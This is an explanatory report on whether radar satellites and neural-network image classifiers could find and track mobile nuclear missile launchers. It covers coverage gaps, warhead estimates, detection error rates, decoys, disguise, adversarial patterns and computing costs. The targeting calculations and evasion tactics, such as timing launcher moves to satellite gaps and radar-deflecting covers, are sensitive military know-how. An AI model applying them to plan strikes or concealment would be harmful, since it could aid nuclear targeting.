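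Small commercial radar satellites are much cheaper than large ones, but the cost of covering a given area has fallen much less. The Finnish company ICEYE builds radar satellites that weigh 85 kilograms, cost $5 million to $10 million each and can show details a quarter of a meter across. But the amount of ground a radar can search depends on its power multiplied by the area of its antenna. By that measure, Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an ICEYE satellite covers about a hundredth as much ground as one of the large radars in the 2007 study. Matching one large satellite would therefore take about a hundred ICEYE satellites, which would cost $500 million to $1 billion, or between half and all of the large satellite's price.

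The main advantage of small satellites is that they can be in many places at once. A thousand of them would search only as much ground as ten large radars, but with far shorter gaps between passes. That suits an attacker who already knows roughly where each launcher is and wants to check frequently, but is less useful for searching a whole country. A small antenna also makes it harder to distinguish a slow truck from the ground, and even the 40-square-meter antennas had trouble with vehicles moving at less than about 32 kilometers an hour.

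### What happens in a gap

Suppose a satellite loses sight of a launcher and the next satellite arrives 10 minutes later. At 40 kilometers an hour, the launcher can drive about 6.7 kilometers in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of π × 6.7² ≈ 140 square kilometers. The area grows with the square of the time, so after 20 minutes it is about 560 square kilometers.

The launcher also keeps moving while a missile flies toward it. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, calculated how many warheads the United States would need to destroy one Chinese launcher if it knew the launcher's position when it fired. He assumed that a missile fired from a submarine 4,000 kilometers away arrives after 14 minutes. A 100-kiloton warhead destroys any launcher within about 2.9 kilometers. Where there are few roads, the warheads need to cover only the roads the launcher could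 have reached in that time, but where the road network is dense, they must cover the whole circle it could have reached.

The first row below gives Li's result for a launcher moving at 40 kilometers an hour. The other rows apply his method to a launcher that the satellites lost track of some time before the attacker fired.

| Time since the last sighting when the missile is fired | Area the launcher could reach before impact | Warheads needed for one launcher |
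|---|---|---|
| None | about 270 km² | 8 to 16 |
| 10 minutes | about 800 km² | 24 to 49 |
| 30 minutes | about 2,700 km² | 80 to 160 |

Li expected China to have about 20 such launchers. At 16 warheads each, destroying all of them would take 320 warheads, and he concluded that mobility alone would not protect them. China now has around a hundred. With a 10-minute gap, destroying a hundred launchers would take at least 2,400 warheads, more than twice the roughly 970 on American submarine missiles. The number of launchers therefore matters as much as the length of the gap, which is one reason Lieber and Press question further cuts in nuclear arsenals while sensors and weapons improve.

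The circles somewhat overstate the problem, since roads bend and a loaded launcher can't drive at 40 kilometers an hour everywhere. At 20 kilometers an hour, Li's method gives only two to four warheads if there is no gap, but 20 to 40 with a 30-minute gap.

### Crews that move only when nobody is watching

Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a launcher crew with good information can work out when the next gap in coverage will come. It can then drive during the gap and hide before the next satellite appears, which makes the launcher harder to spot than if it moved at random.

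The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021), an unsigned research proposal, argues that even short gaps in satellite coverage can ruin an attacker's ability to track launchers. The uncertainty about a launcher's position grows with each gap. A launcher moving at 40 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within an area of 140 square kilometers after one 10-minute gap, and within about 14,000 after ten such gaps if the crew hides between them. The attacker can reduce that area only by seeing the launcher again, which the crew can delay by staying in a good hiding place.

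Some launchers will be hidden at any given moment, so before striking, an attacker would need to have followed every launcher for days or weeks, in all weather, to know which hiding place each one last entered. A single image of the whole country, however sharp, would not show the hidden launchers.

Li recommended a similar practice for China. He suggested moving the missiles only occasionally, in peacetime and under clouds that would block cameras, and keeping the warheads somewhere safe until the crews needed them. He thought China did not need to keep launchers constantly on the road, because it only had to show that it could move some of them unseen.

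But a crew can use only the hiding places it can reach during a gap. If satellite images show no launcher on the open road after each gap, the attacker can concentrate on tunnels, garages and woods. Years of observation might reveal which of these an army prefers. An army also has to train its crews to time their movements to the satellite schedule. Gaps do not protect a launcher that is still in its garrison when an attack begins.

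### Roads, trees and radar-deflecting covers

The coverage percentages are based on the assumption that any satellite above the horizon can see the launcher. Li examined whether this is true on real roads. On a street with three-story buildings 3 meters from the launcher, a satellite must be at least 51 degrees above the horizon to see over them. But moving-target radar can't detect the launcher within about 20 degrees of straight down, because the echo from the ground is too strong. Li estimated that the radar would have less than a one in four chance of seeing the launcher on such a street. The chance was about the same with steep hills beside the road, and almost zero with trees on both sides.

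The radar can also lose a launcher in the open when it turns, because at some point in most turns the launcher is moving neither toward the satellite nor away from it. Li calculated that a launcher driving across the beam at 20 kilometers an hour would disappear from the radar for 36 to 100 seconds, during which it would travel 200 to 560 meters. The radar could pick it up again on an empty road, but at a busy intersection the operator might not know which of several vehicles was the launcher.

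Li's most striking calculation concerns the shape of the vehicle. A flat-sided metal cover can reflect radar waves away from the satellite instead of back toward it. With a weaker echo, the radar must be closer to detect the launcher, so each satellite watches a smaller area and the constellation needs more of them. Li measured the strength of the echo by radar cross-section, the area of an ideal reflector that would return the same signal:

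| Radar cross-section of the launcher | Satellites needed |
|---|---|
| 10 m² | 21 |
| 2 m² | 50 |
| 0.2 m² | 200 |
| 0.01 m² | 2,139 |

The last row is a theoretical limit that a real truck would be unlikely to reach, partly because its front is hard to cover. A large metal box with tilted sides might also look unusual to a camera in daylight. But a reduction from 10 square meters to 2 would more than double the number of satellites needed. An attacker with hundreds of satellites could partly overcome both covers and roadside obstacles, because several would look at the launcher from different directions and one might have a good view.

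### How many satellites would be enough?

The published estimates range from a few dozen satellites to more than two thousand, largely because they use different definitions of watching a launcher. The estimate of 88 satellites for 75 percent coverage requires only that the satellites be in position to form an image, and it does not account for hiding or attack. Li's estimate of 21 satellites requires them to detect a moving vehicle.

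In *Hide and Seek*, his 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MacDonald modeled an attacker using radar satellites to target mobile launchers. He simulated how often different constellations would detect the launchers, estimated how uncertain each launcher's position would be, and then simulated covering that area of uncertainty with nuclear warheads. He tested this against an opponent equal to the attacker and a weaker one. Tracking required 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and cost roughly a few hundred billion dollars. A constellation of this size would still leave gaps in coverage, but an attacker with enough warheads can tolerate some uncertainty about where the launchers are.

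Li and the Congressional Budget Office both modeled 21 satellites at an altitude of 1,000 kilometers. Li assumed that they would cover 96 percent of the area of interest, while the office found that they could detect a moving vehicle in North Korea at most about 64 percent of the time. Li assumed that the radar could look in every direction and would meet its design goal of detecting anything moving faster than 2.4 kilometers an hour. The office limited each radar to a 90-degree field of view and allowed for the possibility that signal processing might fall short. Li's assumptions therefore favored the United States, but he still concluded that simple countermeasures would prevent continuous tracking.

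The disagreement with Lieber and Press is more about how crews behave than about satellite coverage. According to the proposal published by the Stanton Foundation, Lieber and Press's radar analysis also used 21 satellites and found significant gaps, but it understated what a crew could do during those gaps. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, makes the same criticism of the wider literature, arguing that it assumes crews will operate their launchers badly. He argues that simple changes in how crews operate can keep the missiles safe today, and he expects technical countermeasures to keep them safe in the near future too.

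The criticism is convincing for an army that trains for such tracking and has good information about foreign satellites, but less reassuring for a poor state with few launchers, few tunnels and no way to follow satellites. The models also depend on today's gaps between satellite passes. If several hundred radar satellites cut those gaps to about a minute, a launcher moving at 40 kilometers an hour could travel less than 700 meters between passes, and finding cover in time would become much harder.

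### The constellations in orbit

Radar constellations have grown quickly since these studies. Fetter and Sankaran counted 18 ICEYE satellites, but by the end of 2025 the company had launched more than 60, some of them for government customers. If each covers about a hundredth as much ground as a large radar, all of them together would search less ground than one satellite from the 2007 study, although the newest models are more capable.

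In December 2025, the German armed forces ordered radar images from a joint venture of ICEYE and the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall. The contract, called SPOCK 1, is worth about €1.7 billion and runs until 2030. One purpose is to help protect the German brigade in Lithuania. For that, the operators can concentrate on a border region and look for the movement of large units. This is much easier than following every launcher in Russia, and the Congressional Budget Office found that even small constellations could do it.

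The United States has the most ambitious program, but much of it is secret. The National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites, launched more than 200 satellites in roughly two years up to late 2025. It is also working with the US Space Force on satellites that detect moving vehicles, as the Air Force's JSTARS radar aircraft used to do. Those aircraft could not fly over an opponent's territory in peacetime, and the Air Force retired the last one in 2023. The government hasn't published how many satellites carry moving-target radar, so outsiders can't tell whether the United States is close to MacDonald's threshold of 50.

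China launched more than 400 satellites in two years as it expanded military surveillance and targeting from space, according to Fetter and Sankaran. In 2023 it placed a radar imaging satellite, Ludi Tance-4, in a geosynchronous orbit about 36,000 kilometers up, where it can keep the same part of the Earth in view without gaps between passes. But the satellite's resolution is about 20 meters, so an 18-meter launcher would fill less than one pixel. For land-based missiles, China's satellites would matter more to Russia or India than to the United States, which keeps its land-based missiles in silos.

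### Jamming and attacks on satellites

A defender can also interfere with the satellites directly. The proposal from the Stanton Foundation calls space radar a potential single point of failure, because no other satellite sensor can search large areas at night and through cloud. If a defender defeated the radar, the gaps in camera coverage would return.

Jamming is the cheapest way to do this. As with active sonar, a radar's signal loses strength on the way out and on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. A jammer's signal travels only one way, so it weakens with the square of distance. A fairly small transmitter on the ground can therefore drown out the echoes that reach a satellite 1,000 kilometers away. Modern radar antennas can suppress interference from one direction, but this becomes harder when several jammers transmit from different places.

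Jamming also shows the attacker that someone in the area has a reason to hide, and radio satellites can locate the transmitter. So the defender would also have to jam many areas with no launchers. The defender would probably save its best countermeasures for a crisis, which would leave the attacker unsure whether its tracking would still work. Fetter and Sankaran expect that uncertainty to persist, because an attacker can adapt to countermeasures during a long conventional war but would have little chance to do so just before a nuclear one.

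Russia and China are also developing weapons that can destroy satellites, and American officials worry that both would use them early in a war. A constellation of 21 satellites costing $1 billion each would be an attractive target. Larger constellations are harder to disable. Based on the curve in the 2007 study, destroying 20 of 88 satellites would reduce average coverage only from 75 to about 66 percent. Fetter and Sankaran note that one rocket can launch 60 of SpaceX's Starlink communication satellites, so the owner of a constellation of small satellites could replace losses quickly.

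But to move its launchers, a defender only has to disable the satellites due overhead in the next half hour, not the whole constellation. The other side might see the attack as the start of a war and strike before the launchers have dispersed. Jamming carries less of that risk because the defender can switch it off, and it leaves no debris to threaten the defender's own satellites.

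## Can algorithms tell launchers from trucks and decoys?

Neural networks can help people find large missile sites in satellite images many times faster, with no loss of accuracy. Picking out a single launcher among ordinary trucks is much harder. A launcher covers few pixels, and trucks may outnumber launchers by a thousand to one or more. Even a low error rate then produces more false reports than true ones, and the launchers' owner can raise that rate with disguises and decoys.

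### How a network searches an image

To search a large satellite image, a program cuts it into small overlapping squares called chips. A neural network scores each chip by how closely it resembles the target, and the program keeps every chip that scores above a threshold. One target usually produces detections in several overlapping chips, so the program merges neighboring detections into one.

Researchers describe the errors with two main measures. Recall is the share of real targets that the system reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real. A third measure, F1, combines them:

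F1 = 2 × true reports / (2 × true reports + false reports + missed targets)

A system that finds 15 of 16 targets and makes no false reports has a recall of 94 percent, a precision of 100 percent and an F1 of 97 percent.

Accuracy, the share of all chips or vehicles classified correctly, is a poor measure when targets are rare. If one vehicle in a thousand is a launcher, a program that never reports a launcher is 99.9 percent accurate. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, calculated that a detector classifying 64-meter-wide chips with 99 percent accuracy would make about 88,000 errors in 10,000 square kilometers of images. Searching a country the size of North Korea would produce about a million errors.

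### The search for Chinese air-defense sites

Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, tested a neural network by having it search about 88,600 square kilometers of southeastern China for anti-aircraft missile sites. Their training set contained only 94 Chinese sites, all outside the search area. They rotated, flipped and shifted images of these sites to produce almost 900,000 training examples, and made about 3.6 million counterexamples from places 5 kilometers from the sites.

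The search area contained 16 sites. The program cut the images into 19.7 million tiles, and the network scored about 9,300 of them above the threshold. Merging neighboring detections left about 2,100 candidate locations, of which 15, or less than 1 percent, were real sites. That precision would be useless for aiming weapons. But the candidates covered only 0.15 percent of the search area, so people could check them quickly.

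After the network had spent about 13 hours processing the images, four beginners needed 42 minutes on average to review all the candidates. Three students with more experience took an average of 60 hours to search the same area without the network. Both groups had an F1 score of about 90 percent. SpaceNews incorrectly reported the 42 minutes as the computer's search time.

The network detected the sixteenth site, giving one chip there a score of 0.99999. No neighboring chip passed the threshold, so the program discarded the detection as a stray and no reviewer saw it.

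Cannaday and colleagues repeated the search with a newer network, which found all 16 sites and made 338 false reports. They then trained more networks to recognize parts of a site, such as launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles, and checked each candidate for these parts. The best combination kept all 16 sites and reduced the false reports to 39. A stricter combination made 11 false reports but missed one site. In three years, precision without any human review rose from below 1 percent to 29 percent with every site found. Image recognition has improved further since.

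### From fixed sites to single launchers

An air-defense site is much easier for an algorithm to find than a launcher. A site 200 meters across covers about 31,000 pixels in an image with 1-meter resolution, and its ring of launch pads makes a distinctive pattern. A launcher 18 meters long and 3 meters wide covers 54 pixels, or 216 at half-meter resolution. Curt Davis, who worked on both Missouri studies, said in an article by Jeremy Hsu that it was an open question how well such networks would recognize mobile launchers and other small objects over large areas.

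Finding a site also doesn't reveal whether a launcher is there. Marcum and colleagues note that crews routinely move launch vehicles between sites or store them in nearby buildings, so a site that looks empty may still be in use. Roofs at the garrisons of nuclear missile units can also hide whether the launchers are inside.

A launcher parked away from its base also lacks the surroundings that help a network recognize it. Cannaday and colleagues trained a detector that found 99.7 percent of air-defense launch vehicles in a test on prepared images. When they added empty launch pads and missiles to the counterexamples, the share it found fell to 97.5 percent. They attributed the drop to the detector having to ignore the pad and concentrate on the smaller object. The original detector had apparently relied partly on the pad, which would be missing if a ballistic-missile launcher were parked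 in a forest clearing.

Researchers have long used MSTAR, an American dataset of radar images from the 1990s, to test target-recognition algorithms. It covers 15 kinds of target, including tanks and armored personnel carriers. Marcum and colleagues cite a program that identified them with 96 percent accuracy.

Results on MSTAR exaggerate how well a network would do in the field. The aircraft photographed a small number of vehicles on open ground, and the usual test uses training and test images taken from nearly the same angle, with the radar pointed down at 17 and 15 degrees. Different types of vehicle also stood on different patches of ground, so a network can partly learn to recognize the ground instead of the vehicle. And in the test, the network has to identify which of several known vehicles is in the image, while an attacker would need to know whether any of thousands of vehicles is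 a launcher.

ATRNet-STAR, a radar dataset that Chinese researchers released in 2025, is a harder test. It has more than 190,000 images, about ten times as many as MSTAR, and covers 40 types of vehicle with more varied terrain and viewing angles. But even a high score on it would not show how many false reports a network would produce across a whole country.

A change of viewing angle can make a previously accurate detector unreliable. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program that learned to recognize a surface-to-surface missile from images taken at a slant. The Air Force then tested it on images of several missiles taken from almost directly above. The program's output indicated a 90 percent success rate, but it was right only 25 percent of the time. A commander could allow for a known 25 percent success rate, but would have no reason to if the reported rate was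 90 percent.

A network has even less information about a moving launcher, because moving-target radar shows it as little more than a dot. The network would have to rely on the launcher's speed and route and on the vehicles around it. Nuclear launchers usually travel with security and support vehicles, so a convoy might be easier to identify than a launcher alone. An army could make the convoy harder to recognize by spreading the vehicles out, but the launcher would then be harder to guard.

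### A hundred launchers among 100,000 vehicles

Suppose 100 launchers are among 100,000 truck-sized vehicles, and a network recognizes 95 percent of the launchers. If it also mistakes 1 percent of the other 99,900 vehicles for launchers, it produces 95 true reports and about 1,000 false ones. A given report is then correct only about 9 percent of the time. Lowering the false-positive rate, the share of other vehicles that the network mistakes for launchers, changes the result greatly:

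| False-positive rate | True reports | False reports | Share of reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, an attacker who fired one warhead at each reported launcher would need 1,094 warheads, more than American submarine missiles carry in total. Five launchers would still survive because the network missed them.

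The result depends just as much on the base rate, the share of launchers among the vehicles examined. Fetter and Sankaran write that even a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent could produce about 100 false targets for every true one. That implies about a million other vehicles for each launcher, compared with about a thousand in the table.

An attacker can reduce false reports by searching a smaller area. If intelligence narrowed the search to 5,000 vehicles near known bases, and all 100 launchers were among them, a false-positive rate of 1 percent would produce only 49 false reports. About two-thirds of the reports would then be true. Such intelligence would reduce false reports as much as making the algorithm 20 times more precise. But if some launchers had left the area, the search would miss them.

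People can also remove false reports by checking the images. The beginners in the Missouri experiment spent little more than a second on each candidate. At that pace, one person could check 1,094 reports in about 22 minutes. This is a strong reply to the base-rate argument when the images are clear enough for a person to recognize a launcher, but checking does not help if the launcher is under a net or looks like a truck. A launcher driving at 40 kilometers an hour could also travel about 15 kilometers in those 22 minutes.

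### Second looks and second sensors

Taking a second image can remove many false reports, as long as the errors in the two images are independent. In the example with 100,000 vehicles and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, if the attacker acts only when the network reports a launcher in both images, false reports fall from about 1,000 to 10, and the network still finds 90 of the 100 launchers. If the attacker takes three images and requires a report in at least two, the network finds 99 launchers and makes about 30 false reports.

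We can reasonably assume that errors caused by a shadow, a passing cloud or an awkward angle are independent, because these conditions change from one image to the next. But a crane truck that resembles a launcher will probably resemble one in every image. If half of the 1,000 false reports come from such vehicles, about 500 remain after the second look, and further looks will not remove them. Similarly, a launcher under a good camouflage net may be hidden in every image.

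A second type of sensor helps more because different things fool it. A painted wooden model might fool a camera but reflect radar differently from a steel vehicle, though a fuel tanker of the right size and shape might fool both sensors. Cannaday and colleagues took all the evidence in their experiment from the same kind of camera image, so a large net could have hidden an entire site. They planned to combine camera and radar images in later work.

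Requiring two sensors to agree also limits when the system can work. An attacker who insisted on a photograph of every launcher would usually have to wait for daylight and a clear sky.

The computer must also establish that both sensors detected the same vehicle. This is simple if the vehicle stays parked, but a launcher that drives off could be anywhere within an area of 140 square kilometers after ten minutes. If 100,000 trucks were spread evenly across a country the size of North Korea, that area would contain about 117 of them. Data fusion therefore works best when launchers stay still or the sensors observe them at almost the same time.

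Paul Bracken's report for the Foreign Policy Research Institute makes a broader case for combining sources. He expects the United States and others to combine satellite images with drone video, phone tracking, hacked computers, security cameras and reports from insiders. He thinks no single technology would produce a breakthrough without the others. An insider, for example, could reveal which truck carries the missile when images can't. But Bracken does not estimate how often such sources would be available or correct.

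### What governments have tried

The best-known government effort became public in June 2018, when Reuters reported on a secret Pentagon program to find hidden nuclear missiles. According to Fetter and Sankaran's summary, the program's researchers were training algorithms to search satellite images and other data for signs that North Korea or another opponent was preparing to launch a missile. The program also aimed to track and target the missiles in a crisis.

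Detecting launch preparations may be easier than following every launcher. Fueling, convoys and unusual activity at known bases can provide clues, and the network needs to detect only some of them. Warning of a launch would help missile defenses and might let an attacker strike one launcher before it fires. It would not reveal the positions of idle launchers.

Two other American programs worked on related problems. Project Maven, which began in 2017, used algorithms to identify targets in drone video from Iraq and Syria. Drones could fly there and watch the same place for hours, which they could not do over Russia or China. A series of military experiments called GIDE tested whether machine learning could give early warning of events such as an army gathering at a border, though an army is much larger and harder to hide than one truck.

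In 2020, Bracken wrote in the FPRI report that the United States, China and Russia were sharply increasing their investment in finding mobile targets. He wrote that the United States was mainly looking for missiles in countries such as North Korea and Iran, China was concentrating on ships and aircraft, and Russia wanted to disrupt NATO's ability to send forces into Poland, the Baltic states and Ukraine. He also wrote that the plans were highly secret, so his account describes what governments wanted but not how well their systems worked.

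Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, agreed that machine learning could in principle help states locate and track mobile missiles, but thought the need for real-time information would limit its use in a disarming strike. They also considered it too immature to use in nuclear operations without human control, and expected cautious governments to adopt it slowly there. Their technical judgment is seven years old, but the weaknesses they described, especially how easily a neural network can be misled, remain relevant.

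### Disguise, decoys and changed routines

An army can hide a launcher by making it look like an ordinary vehicle. Fetter and Sankaran describe a Soviet project of the 1980s to build an intercontinental missile and its launcher into a vehicle that would have looked exactly like a common semi-truck and weighed about as much as a loaded commercial truck. They judge that even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other semi-trucks on Soviet roads.

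If a missile launcher is perfectly disguised as an ordinary truck, an image classifier is no more likely to flag it than any other truck. With 100 disguised launchers among 300,000 trucks, each flagged truck would have a 1 in 3,000 chance of being a launcher, however many the classifier flagged. The crew would also have to behave like ordinary truckers, because guards, escorts or repeated visits to a missile base could give the launcher away. A state might be reluctant to send a nuclear missile along a public road without guards or escorts.

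The Soviet Union never deployed the vehicle. Russia's current Yars launchers are huge, with eight axles, so Russia would need a much smaller missile and a new launcher to copy the idea. A state with shorter-range missiles could build a truck-sized launcher more easily.

Decoys work the other way, by making other objects look like launchers. Suppose an army protects 100 launchers with 1,000 decoys, and the attacker's network never mistakes an ordinary truck for a launcher. If the network cannot tell decoys from launchers, about 9 percent of the launchers it reports will be real. If it rejects 90 percent of the decoys, 100 false targets remain, and about half of the launchers it reports will be real. Decoys are therefore useful even when the network recognizes most of them.

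An army can also change its habits. If a network has learned that launchers park on prepared pads or travel in a certain kind of convoy, crews can avoid both once a crisis begins, leaving the attacker little time to collect new examples and retrain the network. Even unintended changes can fool a system. Fetter and Sankaran recall that Iraqi missiles broke up in flight during the 1991 Gulf War and the debris confused the American Patriot missile defense system. Engineers had to make 11 software changes before Patriot worked against those missiles. An attacker attempting a disarming nuclear strike would have no time for such repairs.

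### Patterns that mislead a network

A hider can exploit weaknesses in the algorithm. Researchers can make a network mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. They have also altered physical objects, such as stop signs, to fool self-driving cars. An army might try painting launchers with a pattern that makes a network classify them as buses, or buses with a pattern that makes it classify them as launchers.

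The army would not need a copy of the attacker's network. Fetter and Sankaran explain that a pattern designed to fool one network often fools others, even those with a different design. The army could train its own network to recognize launchers, find a pattern that fools it, and hope the pattern also fools the attacker's network.

That hope could be misplaced. In one of the experiments that Fetter and Sankaran cite, the researchers built their substitute using the labels that the other system assigned to their images. A missile unit would not see the output of an enemy's secret system. A painted pattern would also have to work despite mud, shadows, changing angles and half-meter pixels, and paint alone would do little against radar.

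Defending a network against such tricks is difficult. In 2020, researchers defeated 13 recently proposed defenses by adapting the attack to each one. Fetter and Sankaran report that nobody has found either a defense that works against every attack or an attack that works against every defense. Neither the side hiding launchers nor the side hunting them can therefore be sure in advance whether the tricks will work. This uncertainty is a greater problem for the hunter if it must succeed against almost every launcher.

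Horowitz and colleagues describe another method, data poisoning, in which an opponent manipulates the examples used to train a network. A state might do this without hacking anything, for example by displaying launchers with a distinctive cover in peacetime and removing the covers in a crisis. A network trained mainly on the peacetime images might have learned to look for the cover. Varied training data would reduce the risk, but an attacker can collect images only of launchers that the other side displays or fails to hide.

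### Does AI favor deception?

In his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, the RAND researcher Edward Geist doubts that AI will make nuclear forces transparent, because states can also use it to mislead an opponent's sensors and algorithms.

There are good reasons to expect this on land. The hider controls the launchers and decides what the other side sees in peacetime. It can buy commercial satellite images of its own decoys, test its own networks on them and improve the decoys that fail. Generative models can add false radio traffic, which Fetter and Sankaran think would be hard to distinguish from real transmissions. In his FPRI report, Bracken also expects states to generate false voices, images, texts and intercepted messages to mislead others about where their missiles are and how ready they are to fire.

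The main counterargument is that a decoy must fool several sensors at once. A cheap decoy may look right to a camera but have the wrong radar echo, give off no engine heat and never move. False radio traffic is less convincing if no vehicle is visible at its source.

Combining sensors helps less when the decoys are better. Suppose there are 100 launchers and 1,000 decoys, and each of three sensors recognizes a real launcher 95 percent of the time, with independent errors. If poor decoys fool each sensor 10 percent of the time, an attacker who accepts any target reported by at least two sensors finds about 99 launchers and accepts 28 decoys. If better decoys fool each sensor half the time, the attacker accepts 500 decoys. Requiring all three sensors to agree reduces that to 125, but the attacker misses 14 launchers.

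An attacker using several sensors could therefore recognize a poor state's inflatable decoys, but a rich state's realistic decoys could still leave the attacker with too many false targets or too many missed launchers. Hiding a launcher can also be simpler than building a convincing decoy, since a tunnel blocks both cameras and radar.

But deception protects a launcher from destruction more reliably than it deters an attack, because deterrence depends on the attacker knowing that it may have been deceived. If decoys fool a system that still reports being right 90 percent of the time, as the Air Force program did, leaders might start a war that they would have avoided had they known the system's true accuracy, even though the launchers would survive the strike.

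## How much computing does tracking need?

Recognizing launchers in satellite images and submarines in sonar recordings takes little computing compared with today's general AI models. One AI chip could train a basic image network in less than two hours, then use it to search a million square kilometers in about half an hour. Networks 100 times larger would need a few hundred chips to watch an area that size continuously. Some related tasks could need far more computing, such as simulating ocean sound in three dimensions or having a general AI model examine every piece of every image.

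### Training a basic network

Suppose an image network uses 8 billion (8×10⁹) FLOP to classify one tile of 224 by 224 pixels, about as much as ResNet-50, a standard image network from 2015. Here, a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as in Our World in Data's statistics on AI training. Some software counts the pair as one, which halves the total.

During training, the computer must also work out how to adjust the network after it classifies each tile. That takes about twice as much arithmetic as the classification itself, so each training example costs three times 8 billion FLOP. If a team goes through one million labeled tiles 100 times, the total is

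3 × 8×10⁹ × 10⁶ × 100 = 2.4×10¹⁸ FLOP

AI developers mostly use accelerators, chips that do many calculations in parallel. *TESSERA v2* (Ball, Feng and colleagues, 2026) puts the maximum speed of one common accelerator, Nvidia's H100, at about 9.9×10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Real programs run well below the maximum. At about 40 percent of it, or 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, one H100 would finish the training in 100 minutes. Developers usually train many versions before they settle on one, but even 100 trial runs of this size would take the same chip only about a week.

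A sonar network could take less computing to train because there are so few public recordings. DeepShip's 47 hours of ship sound make about 56,000 three-second clips. If the network treats a picture of each clip as one tile, 100 passes through the collection would take less than six minutes.

### Searching images and listening for submarines

At half-meter resolution, a million square kilometers contain 4×10¹² pixels, or about 80 million tiles. Classifying each tile once takes 6.4×10¹⁷ FLOP, or about 27 minutes on one accelerator at the same speed. Overlapping the tiles by half in each direction, so that every launcher appears whole in at least one tile, quadruples the number of tiles and raises the time to a little under two hours.

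The Missouri team's program took about 13 hours to search 19.7 million tiles in 2017. At 8 billion FLOP per tile, one modern accelerator could do the arithmetic in less than seven minutes, although loading the images would add time.

Tracking requires repeated searches. According to Fetter and Sankaran, Planet plans to photograph targets up to 30 times a day at a resolution of 0.3 meters. If those visits covered the whole million square kilometers, the basic network would need about one and a half accelerators. It would need about three to process half-meter images of the same area every 10 minutes, and about 45 to do so for an area the size of Russia. No known constellation can supply images that often over an area that large.

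For sonar, suppose a navy has 1,000 arrays that each listen in 100 directions, called beams, and the network classifies every beam once a second. That makes 100,000 classifications a second, or 8×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so two accelerators could handle all the arrays. Over a year, they would perform about 2.5×10²² FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the computing used to train the image network.

Combining the sonar reports need not add much computing. Suppose a computer divides a bastion of 3 million square kilometers into squares 100 meters wide and tests 100 combinations of speed and direction in each. That gives 3×10¹⁰ possible states for a submarine. If the computer uses 1,000 FLOP on each state every 10 seconds, it needs 3×10¹² FLOP per second, less than 1 percent of one accelerator's speed. Following several submarines at once takes more computing because the number of ways to assign contacts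 to tracks grows very quickly, but trackers can discard unlikely assignments early.

### Networks 100 times larger

A larger network might recognize fainter sounds or partly hidden vehicles. If a network uses 100 times as many FLOP per tile, and the number of tiles stays the same, every total grows 100-fold:

| Task | Basic network | Network 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Training on one million tiles, 100 passes | 2.4×10¹⁸ FLOP, or 100 minutes on one accelerator | 2.4×10²⁰ FLOP, or 7 days on one accelerator |
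| Searching a million km² once at 0.5 meters | 6.4×10¹⁷ FLOP, or 27 minutes on one accelerator | 6.4×10¹⁹ FLOP, or 44 hours on one accelerator |
| Searching the same area every 10 minutes | 3 accelerators | 270 accelerators |
| Classifying sound from 1,000 arrays | 2 accelerators | 200 accelerators |

Running 200 accelerators for a year at €2 an hour each would cost about €3.5 million, which is still modest for a government.

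But larger networks usually need more training examples too. If the training set also grew 100-fold, training would take 2.4×10²² FLOP, or about 17 hours on 1,000 accelerators. Ball and colleagues trained 395 networks of different sizes on satellite data and found that the training set should grow even faster than the network. With twice as much computing, a team should make its network about 1.28 times as large and use about 1.55 times as much data. They suspect this is because repeated satellite observations of the same place contain little new information. Their result applies to one type of network and to images with a resolution of 10 meters, so the best balance for finding launchers may differ.

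A navy could use much more computing by training on everything it records. Ten years of sound from the 1,000 arrays would contain about 3×10¹³ one-second beam recordings. One training pass through all of them would take about 8×10²³ FLOP for the basic network and 8×10²⁵ for the larger one. The second figure is close to the training compute of the largest general AI models. But most of the recordings would contain only ordinary ocean noise, so training on a small sample would probably work almost as well.

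### What published models have used

Published models provide a check on these estimates. Many recent ones are foundation models, which researchers train on large amounts of unlabeled data and then adapt to particular tasks with a smaller number of labeled examples.

Ball and colleagues' 395 training runs each used between about 10¹⁵ and 7×10¹⁸ FLOP, so the basic network falls within that range. They then trained a model with 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 512 accelerators, using data from about 14 billion locations. Their formula for training compute gives roughly 5×10²¹ to 6×10²¹ FLOP for that model. The 395 earlier runs together used less than a tenth of that.

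Other teams report only how long they used their chips. According to *FLORO* (2026), a paper on a model for ecological mapping, TerraMind-L took 7,680 hours on A100 accelerators, and FLORO took 480 hours on older V100s. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a general language model, that model took about 250,000 chip-hours on A100s and 5.7×10²² FLOP, an average of about 6×10¹³ FLOP per second for each chip. At the same rate, TerraMind-L would have taken nearly 2×10²¹ FLOP. A V100 can do at most about 1.25×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so FLORO took no more than about 2×10²⁰ FLOP.

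Radar models can be smaller still. *Data-Efficient ConvNeXt Pretraining for High-Resolution Sentinel-1 GRD SAR Representation Learning* (2026) describes SparK-SAR, a model trained on radar images of 243,968 places around the world. The longest reported run took 35.6 hours of V100 time, or at most 1.6×10¹⁹ FLOP. All experiments for another radar model, described in *A Complex-valued SAR Foundation Model Based on Physically Inspired Representation Learning* (2025), ran on eight A100s.

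| Model | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Basic image network | 2.4×10¹⁸ |
| SparK-SAR (radar) | up to 1.6×10¹⁹ |
| FLORO (several sensors) | up to 2×10²⁰ |
| TerraMind-L (several sensors) | about 2×10²¹ |
| TESSERA v2, largest model (camera and radar) | about 5×10²¹ to 6×10²¹ |
| EngGPT2 (general language model) | 5.7×10²² |
| Grok-3 (general language model) | more than 10²⁶ |

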